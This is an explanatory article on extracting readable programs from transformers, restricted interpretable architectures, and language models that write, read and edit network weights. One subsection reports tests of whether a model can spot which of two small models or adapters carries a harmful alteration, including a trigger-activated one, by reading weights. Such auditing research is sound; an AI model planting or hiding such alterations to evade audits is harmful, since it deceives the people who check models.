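The extracted sorting program differs from the four-line program that Tracr compiles. The network writes the sorted list one number at a time, and its single head gives the most weight to the smallest number larger than the current one. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the head at 9 attends mostly to 10. An MLP then turns this mixture into a definite answer. When no larger number exists, the head spreads its attention widely, which causes the MLP to end the list. The procedure takes one layer because it never works out every number's final position at once.

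For balanced brackets nested at most four deep, the program has four lines. It computes the frequencies of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is always exactly one start marker, so dividing the difference between the two bracket frequencies by the marker's frequency gives the number of open brackets. Suppose the input so far is the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket. The frequencies are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4, and (2/4 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1, so one bracket is open. An MLP allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is, and the end of the string if none are.

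Some programs are messier. In the network for brackets nested up to 12 deep, one MLP gives slightly wrong scores and another corrects them. A two-layer network that had to find the more frequent bit in three interleaved strings produced a program of about 20 lines. A four-layer network for the same task produced a seven-line program, including one line that selects every third position.

### Which networks could be decompiled

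Huang and colleagues trained small transformers in the style of GPT-2 (an early language model) on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The networks had one, two or four layers and learned from inputs of up to 50 tokens. They were tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, and the researchers counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90 per cent of the longest inputs right. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best of all the combinations of settings they tried.

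| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic tasks** | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| **Formal languages** | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This fits the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. The three unsuccessful algorithmic tasks were parity, addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. Zhou and colleagues could not find short programs for these same three tasks.

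Comparisons within a task are better evidence, because they rule out the explanation that some tasks are easier to decompile. A two-layer network that copied lists of distinct numbers was right on 99 per cent of the longest inputs, and the method decompiled it. A four-layer network did equally well on short inputs but got none of the longest ones right, and the method failed on it. The same pattern held for every algorithmic network in the main comparison. The method also failed on versions of the two-layer network from earlier in training, including one that was already 99.9 per cent accurate on short inputs.

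Some entries in the table deserve less weight. The addition network got only half the inputs right, even at the lengths it was trained on, so it had hardly any method to extract. Three of the nine successful languages need no attention. The program for strings made only of 1s is just a constant, and the programs for the other two are tables of which token may follow which.

The connection is also looser when the researchers repeat the training. They trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting values:

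| Task | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent bit, three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, all tokens different | 7 | 7 |
| Copy, all neighbouring pairs different | 10 | 7 |
| Reverse, all tokens different | 8 | 9 |

Generalisation and successful decompilation are clearly correlated, but neither guarantees the other. On the interleaved strings, the method decompiled two of the ten networks, even though none of the ten generalised.

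Replacing matrices with library patterns had little effect on match accuracy overall, and the average over all successful networks ended at 95 per cent. But two of the published programs fell below the 90 per cent threshold. The long program for interleaved strings dropped from 92 to 80 per cent, and one of the counting programs dropped from 94 to 86. Both still count as successes because they met the threshold before the replacement.

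### What a failure means

When the method fails, either the network has no short program or the method can't find one that exists. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for networks that don't generalise, and regard the failures as a finding about transformers. Part of their evidence is that most of these networks stayed complicated even when they kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections.

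They also checked whether the test was unfair. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that fails on long inputs may behave erratically on them. So they took six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer inputs, and tried to match them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three could then be decompiled. The other three still could not, even though they were almost perfectly correct on these shorter inputs. Those three apparently solve their tasks in a way that no short D-RASP program captures, or at least none that the method can find.

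The method failed on five languages even though the networks had generalised, most likely because of its assumption about layer normalisation. The clearest case is brackets nested up to three deep. A short program for depth three almost certainly exists, since the method succeeded with depths of two, four and twelve. The network was perfect on every length tested, but its layer normalisation could not be made linear.

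Another of the five languages may really have no C-RASP program. In each of its strings, the last symbol other than a 2 must be a 0, and C-RASP can't check that kind of condition. The network still scored 100 per cent, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy.

When decompilation succeeds, the resulting program is more closely tied to the network than one fitted only to its inputs and outputs, because pruning starts from the network's own computation. But the test for accepting the program is still whether its behaviour matches the network's, and another short program might match it equally well.

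### From small networks to language models

All these transformers were small, and each learned a single task. They used absolute position encodings, in which every position has its own learned vector. Many current language models encode positions in other ways, but Huang and colleagues chose absolute encodings because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for them.

Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to a language model. In their presentation of the work, they say that a whole language model probably can't be decompiled into a short program. This seems right, since a model that has learned grammar and many facts has to store them somewhere, and a program with the same knowledge would have to be long.

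They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular subtasks. The best evidence so far is the induction head, which works the same way in real language models as in the seven-line copying program. But researchers had already found induction heads by other means. Nobody has shown that this method can find an unknown program inside a language model, where the relevant heads and MLPs also take part in many other tasks.

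## Networks trained so that they can be read as programs

Decompiling an ordinary transformer is hard partly because nothing in its training favours readability. Researchers can instead restrict a network before training so that whatever it learns is easier to read. Cajal compiles part of a network in advance, whereas in the designs described here, training determines the whole procedure and people choose only the form it can take.

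### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) based the design in *Learning Transformer Programs* on RASP and Tracr. Each variable, such as `tokens` or `positions`, has its own part of the residual stream, as in Tracr's models.

A head has to choose exactly one variable as the query, one as the key and one to copy. It also has a table that matches each query value with exactly one key value, such as position 3 with position 2. The head copies from the nearest position with the matching key, or from the first token if there is no match. Another type of head counts matches, and each MLP is equivalent to a lookup table with two inputs.

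Gradient descent can't adjust these all-or-nothing choices directly. During training, the method gives every option a score, adds random noise so that the network tries different options, divides by a number called the *temperature*, and applies softmax. Ignoring the noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at a temperature of 3, so the head reads a blend of three variables. At 0.01, practically all the weight is on the first variable. Training gradually lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01. After training, the software keeps the best option for each choice and writes the network out as Python code with exactly the same behaviour.

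In one small task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network has to give the number that followed this letter earlier, so the answer for b3c4a3c is 4. A network with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs got every test input right. This is its program, shortened and with clearer names:

```
def before(q, k):            # q and k are positions
    if q == 2: return k == 1
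    if q == 3: return k == 2
    ...
prev = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, before), tokens)

def same_letter(q, k):       # q is a token, k a value of prev
    if q == "a": return k == "a"
    if q == "b": return k == "b"
    ...
found = aggregate(select_closest(prev, tokens, same_letter), tokens)
```

This is an induction head, the same mechanism that Huang and colleagues decompiled from an ordinary transformer. In b3c4a3c, the last c finds the position where `prev` is c and copies the 4 from there. In the full version of `before`, position 9, the last one, mistakenly reads from position 0 instead of 8. Nothing later uses that value, so training did not correct it.

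Besides the Python code, the program includes a final table of ordinary decimal weights. It uses these weights to turn the variables at each position into a score for every possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score.

### Accuracy and length

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used for RASP, with inputs of up to 16 tokens for brackets and 8 for the rest. They measured the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new networks on the same tasks and also measured how often the complete answer was correct. The last column shows their results:

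| Task | Correct tokens (%) | Lines of Python | Correct complete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0 | 160 | 100.0 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 635 | 100.0 |
| Reverse the input | 99.8 | 713 | 99.8 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3 | 892 | 98.6 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1 | 733 | 95.8 |
| Count the distinct tokens that are as frequent as this one | 98.4 | 423 | 97.5 |
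| List tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 666 | 16.5 |

The learned programs are much longer than the ones people write. A person can write a sorting program in four lines of RASP, while the learned sorters rely partly on rules of thumb. For example, a head in one sorter checks whether the list contains a 1 when computing the output for an early position, and a 4 for a later one. If the number is there, the head makes it a more likely output at that position.

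Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks. Both kinds of network got worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, but Transformer Programs got worse much faster. In the hardest setting, with 16 different tokens and inputs of up to 16 tokens, they scored more than 50 percentage points lower than ordinary transformers.

The main obstacle seems to be training. A two-layer Transformer Program can reverse inputs of any length, but networks trained from random values scored only about 24 per cent at length 16. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9 per cent and the third reached 81 per cent. The learned programs also have a maximum input length, because their tables of numbered positions have no entries beyond it. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) similarly says that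 the design is not meant to produce programs that work at every input size.

The results on real text are better. When labelling people, places and organisations in news sentences, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1 (which combines precision and recall), while an ordinary transformer scored 70.5. But the ordinary network was small, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2, so this is weak evidence that the restrictions don't reduce performance. On four text classification tasks, the two designs' scores differed by no more than about three points. On three of those tasks, a method that ignores word order did nearly as well.

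### Finding mistakes in the code

Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find a mistake that ordinary testing had missed. One of their counting programs was perfect on its test set, but an automatic checker found that it failed on seven 4s in a row. The code counted all seven correctly but then gave the answer 6. No training example had needed the answer 7, so the final table had no column for it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens.

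Lee and colleagues made less progress with the program for listing tokens by frequency. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. The final table then used this count to subtract 8.6 from the score for 3 and only 1.4 from the score for 4, which changed the second token of the output from 3 to 4. This explains one error, but they did not work out the overall method of the program, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLPs.

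They also measured how much accuracy can be lost when blends become discrete choices. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right while it could still blend its options, but the program extracted from the same weights got 14.2 per cent right. Further training towards discrete choices helped, but the final network reached only 56.1 per cent.

### The Discrete Transformer

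Transformer Programs work mainly with categories and small counts, which makes them awkward for arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that every variable in the residual stream is a single number. In their Discrete Transformer, a head copies a number from one position, and a small MLP usually combines two numbers into one. An output layer then adds up the variables with learned weights. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1.

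Zhang and colleagues then work out what each part does. They test whether a head always reads from a fixed number of positions back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For an MLP, they record its inputs and outputs and use *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula that fits them.

One network learned to tell whether the current bit differs from the previous one. Its extracted program amounts to this, with x for the current bit and p for the previous one:

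```
m      = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * m + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * p
```

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. Apart from small errors, this is x + p − 2xp, which has the same form as the parity rule in the MIPS example.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, while MIPS was fully accurate on 21. On the other four, the extracted programs scored 98 and 99 per cent on two tasks, 67 per cent on dividing by 3, and 2 per cent on a physics task about magnetism. The benchmark left out tasks such as recognising palindromes, whose rules don't fit the formulas that the search can produce. Unlike MIPS, the method can also handle numbers that aren't whole. On five tasks with continuous values, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, the typical error was below 0.01.

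The researchers can also steer the network towards a different program. To find the larger of two numbers, it normally computes p + max(0, x − p). Without MLPs, it learned a head that picks the larger number directly. In a task about a spring, the network normally learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When Zhang and colleagues hid the two previous outputs, the network learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Applying the first formula to yₜ₋₁ gives the second, so the two are equivalent.

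These formulas are less exact than the code of a Transformer Program, because they come from fitting sample inputs and outputs. The networks were also small. Each head reads from only one position, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a much looser restriction. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of non-zero weights fell gradually, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many units.

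Such a network contains small circuits, though it doesn't convert into code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it accurate on that task, replacing each removed part with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One MLP neuron detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the position the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from there. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and resembles a RASP `select` followed by an `aggregate`.

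Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to call for two. Unlike the bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted, it doesn't correct for the length of the input, so two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

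In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on the third. Drori also found signs that the removal method can produce circuits that work differently from the full network.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. They then tested the description on new text. They compared a sparse and an ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories, and found reliable descriptions for 9.6 per cent of the non-zero weights in the sparse model and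 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. This supports the claim that sparsity helps, although most non-zero weights in the sparse model still had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### The cost of readability

| | Transformer Programs | Discrete Transformer | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | Separate discrete variables, hard attention and lookup tables | Separate numbers, hard attention and very small MLPs | Nearly all weights are zero |
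| **Readable result** | Python code for the whole network, plus a table of weights | Short formulas fitted to the network's parts | Circuits for single tasks |
| **Cost** | Over 50 points of accuracy in the hardest setting | Fails on some simple arithmetic and physics | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for the same ability |
| **Largest task** | Labelling names in news sentences | Short calculations, including simple physics | Predicting Python code, with circuits only for simple choices |

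Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off most directly. At a fixed total size, a sparser network has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, because there are more possible places for the connections. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge. For comparison, the smaller Qwen model that Chawla and Dhiman used has 800 million weights.

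Restricting activity instead of weights may cost less. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which text would activate the neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. Across 35 models, the prediction error was roughly proportional to

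M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 8^0.4 = 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same. This is a modest price, but all 35 models had only five layers, and it may not stay modest in larger ones.

Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, so they also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the internal states of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

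## Language models that write and read network weights

Tracr, ALTA and Cajal translate programs by fixed rules that their designers worked out. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues) reported that a language model could do similar work without a compiler. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, could write the weights of a small neural network directly, as a long list of numbers. It could also read the weights of some trained networks and name the task they had learned. The researchers call this *weight-space programming*.

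### A Breakout player written in one reply

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Takehi and colleagues used a miniature version with a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The network is a plain MLP, not a transformer. It has 600 inputs, one for each of six kinds of object in each of the 100 squares. These feed into two layers of 32 units, followed by six outputs, one for each action. The network has 20,486 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds to its sum.

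Astra received the game's rules and source code and had to write all the network's weights in a single reply. It could not run code, train the network or watch it play. The network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it scored 25 after 500 million steps.

That comparison overstates Astra's advantage. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that another team reached about 679 on this game with well-tuned PPO, though the two scores may not be directly comparable. In the other two games that Takehi and colleagues tried, the trained networks scored higher, narrowly in Asterix (55 to 53) and clearly in Seaquest (89 to 53).

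Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began their replication the day after the original post appeared. Astra wrote them three Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra might have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data, so they also asked it to write networks for two versions of the game they had invented, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515. A network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version.

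### How the written networks work

The network from the original post has only 815 nonzero weights and uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land, accounting for bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. For example, a ball in column 2, five rows above the paddle and moving diagonally to the right, will land in column 7, so a paddle in column 4 should move right. The network ignores the bricks because a player who always returns the ball will eventually hit them.

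The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, and some reach 1,000. They magnify small differences until each unit is either fully on or fully off, as the factor of 100 does in Tracr's attention heads. In a network trained with PPO, by contrast, nearly all the weights are non-zero, their median size is 0.08, and none is as large as 9.

Astra therefore seems to have designed a short program and then compiled it. The record of earlier models supports this. Goworek and colleagues gave several models almost the same prompt but asked for a Python program instead of weights. These are the average scores:

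| | Released | Breakout, Python | Breakout, weights | Asterix, Python | Asterix, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | July 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | July 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | September 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | September 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

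By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could write an excellent Breakout program but only a poor network, and the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol with Asterix. The next generation of models wrote good networks. Each Python score comes from a single program, and the 112 for Opus 5.5 counts two unfinished attempts as zero, so the scores are only rough. But the gap between programs and networks is large, and it also appears in Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an open-weights model whose Breakout programs averaged 439 while its networks scored between 19 and 68.

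In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) notes that the original study never compared the networks with the same strategy written as ordinary code. These results also supply that comparison. Maier accepts that turning an algorithm into working weights is a real ability, but denies that it shows any understanding of trained weights. That seems right for Breakout, where Astra started from zeros and had no trained weights to understand.

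### Translating the network back into Python

If the network is a compiled program, someone should be able to decompile it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two AI agents, one based on Claude Opus 5.5 and one on Astra, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. The agents had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. They worked separately and finished in about six and four minutes.

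Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, so any disagreements in ordinary play should be rare. The agents also agreed on what each unit does, and their account matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network. In a further test, the researchers told the agents nothing about the game, but the agents still produced matching programs and worked out that the inputs formed a 10 by 10 grid.

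Bad networks were just as easy to decompile as good ones. A Breakout network by Opus 4.5 scored only 1 point, and the programs extracted from it made the same mistakes as the network in every state tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a good Breakout network, decompiled Astra's correctly.

The size of the weights affected which boards the match covered. Astra's decision units always switch fully on or off, so the extracted programs agree with its network even on boards that cannot occur in a game. Opus 5.5's network uses weights of only 3 and −3 in those units, and exact rules for it hold only on boards that can occur.

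Like Tracr's models, these networks are much easier to decompile than trained ones, so the agents' success is only weak evidence that they could decompile a trained network.

### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this approach because a few rules are enough to play it well. Nobody knows a comparably short program for recognising handwritten digits, so Goworek and colleagues used that task as a contrast. The network again had two hidden layers of 32 units, but its 784 inputs were the pixels of an image. Astra had to write the weights in one reply without seeing any of the images.

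| | Correct on 10,000 test images (%) |
|---|---|
| **Guessing** | 10 |
| **Astra's networks, average of three** | 50 |
| **Comparing each image with the average image of each digit** | 82 |
| **Training a network of the same design** | 97 |

Astra used the same plan each time. The first layer detected ink in certain regions, strokes and the insides of loops, and the second compared the results with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks correctly identified 74 to 86 per cent of 0s and 1s, but only 17 to 23 per cent of 9s. Networks that Astra wrote for digits rotated by a quarter turn also averaged about 50 per cent, so Astra was probably not recalling a known network.

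However, the digit test differs from the Breakout test in two ways. Recognizing digits has no known short program, and Astra also had less information. The simple method and the trained network both used 60,000 example images, while Astra had only a general idea of what digits look like. In Breakout, it had the source code, which fully specifies the game. A fairer test might let Astra study some examples first. Even so, it got half the digits right, far more than guessing would, so it can turn vague knowledge into weights, though not very well.

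### Naming a game from its weights

Takehi and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether Astra could tell from a network's weights which game it was trained on. They trained networks on Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and showed Astra all 17,253 weights of each. Astra named all four games without tools. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each identified the game correctly in all 12 attempts, but both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix.

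Most of this information is in the first layer. The prompt labelled the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and each input belonged to a known square. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to calculate the size of the weights from each square and drew the result as a heatmap. In the Breakout network, the large "agent" weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, they trace the corridors of a maze. This happens because gradient descent doesn't change the weights from an input if its object never appears on that square, so they keep their small starting values.

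Goedecke therefore thinks that the ability is not superhuman and that a good human researcher could do everything in the original post. On this view, Astra is remarkable for its mental arithmetic rather than its insight into networks.

A smaller model can sometimes do this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) ran an open-weight model at home, and it named three of the games, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. Goworek and colleagues gave the same model 132 attempts and found it much less reliable. It was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on shuffled weights.

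To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original study and asked Astra about each one three times:

| | What Astra found | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Whac-A-Mole** | The name of the game and all nine holes | The player hits a mole by choosing to stay still |
| **A falling asteroid tries to hit a spaceship that shoots at it** | The asteroid moves down past hazards to a target on the bottom row | The spaceship fires the hazards |
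| **A player in the middle row shoots at targets above and below** | The player never leaves the row, and in one attempt, "up" and "down" fire shots | A shot that misses comes round the other side of the screen and can hit the player |

Astra consistently worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three attempts, although its descriptions of the movement were nearly right. The shooting game was a partial exception, because in one attempt Astra noticed that the weights for "up" and "down" were strong even though the player never moved up or down, and inferred that these actions must do something else.

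### Picking out altered language models

Takehi and colleagues suggested that models might one day find hidden problems in other models without running them. Goworek and colleagues tried this with pairs of small language models or adapters (small sets of changes to a model's weights). They told Astra that one of each pair had a harmful alteration and asked it to identify which by reading the numbers as text, without running any code.

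Astra was right in all 10 attempts when the alteration had been part of a model's training from the start. When the alteration came from extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, a result that guessing would match or beat about 17 per cent of the time. Astra chose the harmful adapter in 23 of 32 cases in one test, but did no better than chance in another test where the harmful behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger.

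In these tests, Astra never described what the altered model would do, which an auditor would need to know to judge whether the alteration is dangerous. Even its perfect score came from noticing unusual traces of training, which it then explained incorrectly. A real auditor would also have a harder job, because they would not know in advance that exactly one of two models was harmful.

### Editing trained weights

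The most widely discussed experiment in the original post was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the model's weights, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Maier attributes the gain to reduced repetition, not added mathematical ability. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent, and the same approach hardly helped a model that rarely repeats itself.

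Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the post presents very different methods as a single ability. Astra worked with the raw numbers alone for the small game networks, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs and could run the model on practice problems. Honnibal argues that a single technique that worked in both cases would have been impressive.

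Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, identify the technique in the Qwen edit as a form of *activation steering*, a known method that pushes a model's internal states in a chosen direction. Astra compared short texts with and without repetition to find a direction d that goes with looping, and then subtracted it from some of the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, an edit of this kind gives

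(W − dvᵀ)x = Wx − (v · x)d

The layer's output therefore moves against d by v · x, which depends on the input. In a post that Goworek and colleagues cite, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda similarly describes Astra as surprisingly good at "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". Nanda and Goedecke are impressed by the work but dispute that it requires a new kind of insight into weights.

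Another experiment fits this sceptical reading less well. A trained controller for a simulated car had to back up before jumping over an obstacle, and it failed in all 256 test runs. Astra received the raw weights and a recording of one failed run. It changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single attempt, without tools, and the controller then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. This is the best evidence that Astra can work out what some trained weights do, although it is only one edit to one network.

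### Program-as-Weights: compiling an English description

Many useful tasks resemble digits more than Breakout. A program that flags urgent emails by looking for the word "today" would flag an advertisement for a sale that ends today, and it would miss a message about a deadline at 11:59. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, built a compiler for tasks like this. (This is a different team from the one that designed the Discrete Transformer.) The user describes the task in English, and the system does the rest in about two seconds:

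1. A language model rewrites the description as a "pseudo-program", which is a clear statement of the task with a few examples.
2. A second language model reads the description and the pseudo-program. The system averages this model's internal states into one vector.
3. A small network turns the vector into coefficients for mixing ready-made matrices, 64 for each part of the adapter. The mixtures form an adapter of about 38.5 million numbers.
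4. A fixed language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the interpreter, runs with the adapter attached. It reads the pseudo-program and the user's input, and writes the answer.

The adapter is a *LoRA*, which adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA, to each of the interpreter's weight matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, B could be 1,000 by 64 and A 64 by 1,000, so together they contain 128,000 numbers instead of a million.

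On descriptions that were not in its training data, the system gave exactly the expected answer 74 per cent of the time. A model more than 50 times as large as the interpreter did so 69 per cent of the time when prompted with only the description. On descriptions from users of the public demo, the two were about equal, at 51 and 52 per cent.

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues also compared the system with Python programs that a language model had written for 100 of the tasks, using four test examples for each task. On the 33 tasks where the Python programs failed every example, the adapters got 64 per cent of the examples right. But the adapters did worse than the programs on the 30 tasks where the programs got every example right, scoring 81 per cent.

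This kind of compiling doesn't produce a readable mechanism. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter is opaque and compare it to the binary file that an ordinary compiler produces. But a binary file's source code specifies the steps the computer will carry out, while an instruction like "Decide whether this email is urgent" doesn't. The method has to come from the adapter and the interpreter, whose weights both come directly or indirectly from gradient descent. Someone who knew every mixing coefficient would still need to know what the ready-made matrices do, and those came from training too. In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) rely even more on training, using the adapter only as a starting point and then training it on examples of the task.

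The pseudo-program is readable, and people who saw only this text gave the expected answer in 88 of 100 cases. But the interpreter's performance depends heavily on the adapter. Prompted with the description alone, the interpreter got 10 per cent of the answers right. A single adapter shared by all tasks raised this to 52 per cent, and a separate adapter for each task raised it to 74 per cent. The pseudo-program describes the task but doesn't explain how the interpreter does it.

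## Whether an extracted program is the one the network runs

Someone who says that a network "runs" an extracted program may mean that the two give the same outputs. They may also mean that each intermediate result in the program exists somewhere in the network and affects the network's output as it does the program's. Or they may mean that no other program matches the network in this way.

A program can match a network's outputs without being the one the network runs, even for a task as simple as adding three numbers, x, y and z. One program adds x and y first, another adds x and z first, and a third adds all three at once. Their outputs are always the same, so no test of outputs can show which of them a network runs. Huang and colleagues judge their programs by match accuracy, which is one such test.

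Tracr labels where each variable is in the transformers it compiles, but in a trained network, researchers have to find the variables and then test whether they found the right ones.

### Swapping values between two runs

The standard framework for deciding whether a network runs an extracted program is *causal abstraction*. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the program's variables so that changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which copies an internal value from one run into another.

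Suppose a program computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z. Two networks, each with two hidden units, also add the three numbers correctly. In network A, the first unit holds x + y and the second holds z, while in network B the first holds x + z and the second holds y. To test whether the first unit corresponds to s, a researcher runs the program and both networks on 1, 2, 4 and on 5, 3, 1. The researcher then repeats the run on 1, 2, 4, replacing s in the program and the first unit in each network with their values from the run on 5, 3, 1.

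| | Program | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output for 1, 2, 4** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Output for 5, 3, 1** | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Value copied** | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| **Output after copying** | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Network A passes and network B fails. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same output as the program.

Trained networks rarely keep each value in its own unit. A network could hold 2s + z in one unit and s + 2z in the other, and output a third of their sum. Copying either unit alone gives the wrong result. But a researcher can convert the two units into s and z, swap s, and convert back, which gives 20 and 16 in the two units and an output of 12. This conversion is called an *alignment map*. Researchers usually find one by gradient descent, adjusting the map until the network's outputs after the swaps match the program's.

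Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious program checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers found no group of units that corresponded to these checks, but they did find the checks after rotating the space of the units' activations.

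### One small network, 45,702 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for cases where several explanations pass the same tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

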